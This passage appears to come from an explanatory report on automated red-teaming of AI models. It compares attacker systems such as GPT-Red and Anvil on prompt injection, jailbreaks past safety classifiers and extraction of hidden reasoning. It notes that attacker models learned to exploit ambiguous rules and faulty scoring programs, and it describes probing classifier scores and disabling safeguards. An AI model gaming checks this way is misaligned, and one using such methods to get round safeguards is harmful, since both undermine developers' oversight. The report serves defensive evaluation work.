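| Model planning and writing the attacks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.3% |

The framework worked with all three models, so it does not depend on any one of them. They differed in capability, and Zhou and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro also refused to help with attacks more often than GPT-4.1 did. A newer model may plan attacks better but refuse more often, and an operator who has not trained the model has few ways to reduce the refusals.

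In the Mastermind study, the success rate against GPT-5 ranged from about 30% to 65% depending on the planner. Even a gain that large would leave X-Teaming far behind the counter-trained SEMA-Auto on GPT-6 Astra. Feng and colleagues did not try X-Teaming with newer models, so nobody knows how much of the gap they would close.

The operator of a trained attacker can also move to a stronger base model, but has to train the attacker again. In the SEMA-Auto study this took about two hours on eight processors, so computation is a smaller obstacle than access to the target. In a framework, swapping the model takes almost no effort, though a stronger model usually costs more per call. A swap is the easiest thing to try when a new target comes out, but there is no evidence yet that it is enough against a hardened target.

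## What developers report from their own systems

Developers can practise attacks on their own hardened models without the limits that outsiders face. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results from automated attackers used this way. OpenAI trained a model to carry out attacks, while Anthropic gave an existing model tools and instructions.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a fine-tuned single attacker. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it by self-play. This is reinforcement learning in which the attacker and its targets train at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other's progress. One round works as follows:

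1. The training system picks a task for the target, such as searching the web or editing code, and a place where an outsider could have planted text.
2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the target to send simulated private data to a stranger.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the target, revises them and submits one final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules.
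5. The target carries on with its task after reading the attack, and the system scores both models.

The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. If the target were rewarded for resistance alone, it could score well by abandoning its work whenever it read something suspicious.

Once a target has learned to resist one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. In a smaller trial, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the target learned to block an approach. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, old or new, so the attacker had kept its earlier skills.

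Training against several targets with different weaknesses reduced the loss of diversity in attacks, because no single attack was likely to work on all of them. GPT-Red therefore trained against a range of OpenAI's models, including the most robust earlier ones.

The evidence that the finished attacker still produced varied attacks is weaker. Wallace and colleagues read its attacks and found them diverse, even within the same task, but they report no measurement. Reading the attacks is a sensible check because diversity scores can improve while the strategy stays the same, but outsiders cannot repeat it without access to the attacks.

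OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the scale of a production run but does not give the cost in dollars, so readers cannot calculate how many tests it would take to recover that cost.

### Rejecting invalid attacks

An attacker in training could earn easy rewards by changing things that a real outsider could not. Wallace and colleagues usually let GPT-Red edit only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. For example, it might control part of a web page but not the search tool that found the page. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, and an invalid attack earns no reward.

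Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects messages in which the user supplies the forbidden material and asks only for a superficial change to it, because the reply would give them no new information. The other rejects messages that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

Wallace and colleagues judged the checks to be highly effective after looking at examples, but they report no error rate. Their attackers also commonly exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, a target had to avoid special symbols, and the scoring program counted ordinary Chinese characters as a violation. An attacker can therefore learn to exploit both mistaken judges and badly written scoring programs.

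### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which competitors tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in text the agents read. The researchers removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of the results, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

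Training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, with no attack training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red could also test and revise, and it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of test calls. It also tended to make more test calls.

The human attacks came from the competition, so the comparison did not set equal limits on time or attempts. GPT-Red's testing tool can also return judges' comments and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which competitors would not normally see. The 71-point gap is therefore between people under competition conditions and a trained attacker with unusually good access.

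Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it has not found. The test could not measure that ability because its scenarios and goals were fixed in advance.

A second test compared GPT-Red only with GPT-5.5. Each attacker tried to get a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten new scenarios. Both used the same test environment, could choose which scenario to attack next and could apply what they learned from earlier attempts. The researchers ran each attacker three times and tracked its successes against the number of tokens it used.

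GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and the environment was the same, this is good evidence that the training helped. However, the test was small, used tasks that OpenAI designed, and did not include a multi-agent framework.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether revising attacks helps, using a prompted model with no attack training. With the same number of calls to the target, successive revisions worked better than independent attempts, and the advantage grew with more calls. In PAIR, by contrast, most successes came in the first two rounds. The newer attacker was a stronger model with tools for storing and editing drafts, which may explain why it made better use of failed attempts.

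GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which were to get the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Anyone could check these outcomes without a judge model, but GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close copy to practise on, which a real attacker might not have.

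### What the under-4% figure measures

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested how well the new model resisted them. In the rebuilt competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

The 84% and 4% figures are not directly comparable. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, while the 4% is an average success rate over attempts against GPT-5.6. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about 34% of scenarios. However, the test left out the extra protections that surround a deployed product, so a real attacker's success rate might be lower.

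The other results vary widely with the kind of attack:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red in the rebuilt competition | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |

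The last row includes a deliberately hard test, in which Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the recorded failures may come from unclear tasks or grading mistakes, but the results still show that a rate below 4% in one test does not mean injections have nearly stopped working.

GPT-5.6 may also have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect their target adapted to a narrow attacker. The result for human-written attacks is reassuring, but those attacks were old. In a better test, people or an attacker unrelated to GPT-Red would develop new attacks against GPT-5.6.

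These results provide little evidence about attacks other than prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations.

### How Anthropic's Anvil works

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

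智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's announcement, identifies the system as Anvil and says it starts many separate runs of Claude in parallel. Each run talks to the target, reads its replies and changes its approach. Researchers can suggest strategies at the start. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, also describe Anvil as using Claude to search for jailbreaks.

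Anvil is best described as a single prompted attacker that runs many times at once, much as PAIR runs parallel searches. Neither account mentions training Claude to attack. The runs work independently and do not divide the job into roles such as planner and checker, so Anvil is not a multi-agent framework in the sense used for X-Teaming.

Better tools seem to have made a large difference. On 124 cybersecurity tasks, Anvil succeeded on 118, while Anthropic's previous best automated attacker succeeded on 75 with a similar budget. The older system could return to an earlier point in a conversation, but it lacked tools for exploring complex strategies and for probing the scores of classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and replies.

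Anvil also tended to succeed more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. This is some evidence that switching to a stronger model can help a prompted attacker even against well-defended targets, which X-Teaming's results could not show.

However, the attacking model's own safeguards have to be off. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, usually at the first request. Zhao and Zhang expected safety training to make untrained attackers less practical. That may be happening for outsiders, but a developer can switch off the safeguards on its own model.

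### Anvil against human testers

Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) confirms the biology result without naming Anvil, and 智东西 reports the other two.

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Eight biology questions, each protected by three generations of classifiers | Best submission, after weeks to months | Better in 23 of 24 combinations and equal in one, within 24 to 48 hours |
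| Six cybersecurity tasks on four model versions | Reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations they tried | Success in all 24, with the first in each taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

In the biology test, Anvil had to match the most severe jailbreak that anyone submitted. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks trying to get past the classifiers. They found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average than people's when both had used the same number of requests.

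The 24 results are not fully independent, since each question appears three times. Anthropic also built the attacker, set the goal and judged whether the system had met it. Anvil could probe the classifiers' scores. If bounty participants saw only whether the classifier had blocked them, part of Anvil's lead comes from this extra information.

In the cybersecurity test, Anthropic found that people had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code in nine of their 11 successes. Only the other two met its strict definition, which required the protected target to do every step. That definition is right for testing the target's safeguards, but a real criminal could combine models, so all 11 successes are relevant to assessing the danger.

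People sent 102,200 requests over more than 27 hours before finding their first substantial leak, or about one request a second. They must have used programs to send most of them, so comparing that total with 435 is a poor measure of how much work each side did.

The ratio of 235 to one is also based only on each side's first success. If both had the same constant chance of success per request, Anvil would get a lead this large about once in 236 comparisons. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but the exact ratio means little. By 102,200 requests, when people had their first success, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks, which is a better measure of its lead. The worst leaks that each side found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was mainly in speed and coverage.

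### The attacks that only people found

Anthropic also compared the strategies used in the biology test by having Claude sort samples from both sides into 54 types. People and Anvil shared 30 types, people alone used 18 and Anvil alone used six, for totals of 48 for people and 36 for Anvil.

Anvil usually carried out its strategies better than people did. It had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 types that both used, and the strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used. People may have used a wider range of strategies partly because hundreds of them have taken part in the bounty, and sorting the attacks differently could change the counts. Still, a developer who relied only on Anvil would have missed a third of the types identified, which supports OpenAI's caution about GPT-Red.

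People once had a clearer lead over automated attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defenses that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. However, the human testers could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks were limited to one message. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) reported that a prompted attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, about the same as expert human testers.

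Variety has been the more persistent problem. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that in the company's earlier research, automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. Anvil's six unusual strategies scored well, so the description of new strategies no longer fits. But people still found most of the types that were found only by people or only by automated attackers.

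### Evidence from real use

Developers can compare their tests with what happens on their own services, which no outside study can do. Anthropic did this while improving the classifiers that stop Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning, and measured progress in three ways.

First, it replayed saved attacks, and the share that got past the classifiers fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Second, it let Anvil adapt to each new version and counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. That number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. Third, it measured how often extraction succeeded in real traffic. The rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1.

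All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The saved attacks almost stopped working, while an attacker that could adapt needed only about three times as many requests. A developer who relied on saved attacks alone would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic made other changes during this period, so it does not credit Anvil with all of the improvement in real traffic.

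Anvil can also measure how much work a safeguard adds for an attacker. In the cybersecurity tests, most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the target's safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. This measure is more useful than a success rate for deciding whether a safeguard is worth having, because an attacker with enough time can reach 100% success with or without the safeguard.

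### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it considers the attacker too dangerous to share. Anvil is hard to reproduce because it needs a strong Claude model without the safeguards imposed on ordinary customers.

By contrast, other researchers can use the same tool as the HackAgent study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, and question how it counted successes. But the study used existing attacks, so its low success rates do not rule out weaknesses that a company could find with Anvil.

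The two companies' figures also don't show which design is better. GPT-Red's 84% comes mainly from hijacking agents through planted text, while Anvil's 23 wins come from getting dangerous answers past classifiers. Neither company reports comparing its attacker with the other's, or with a multi-agent framework given the same budget. An independent evaluator with access to both attackers could compare them by giving them the same targets, goals and information, and by limiting each one's target calls and total computation.
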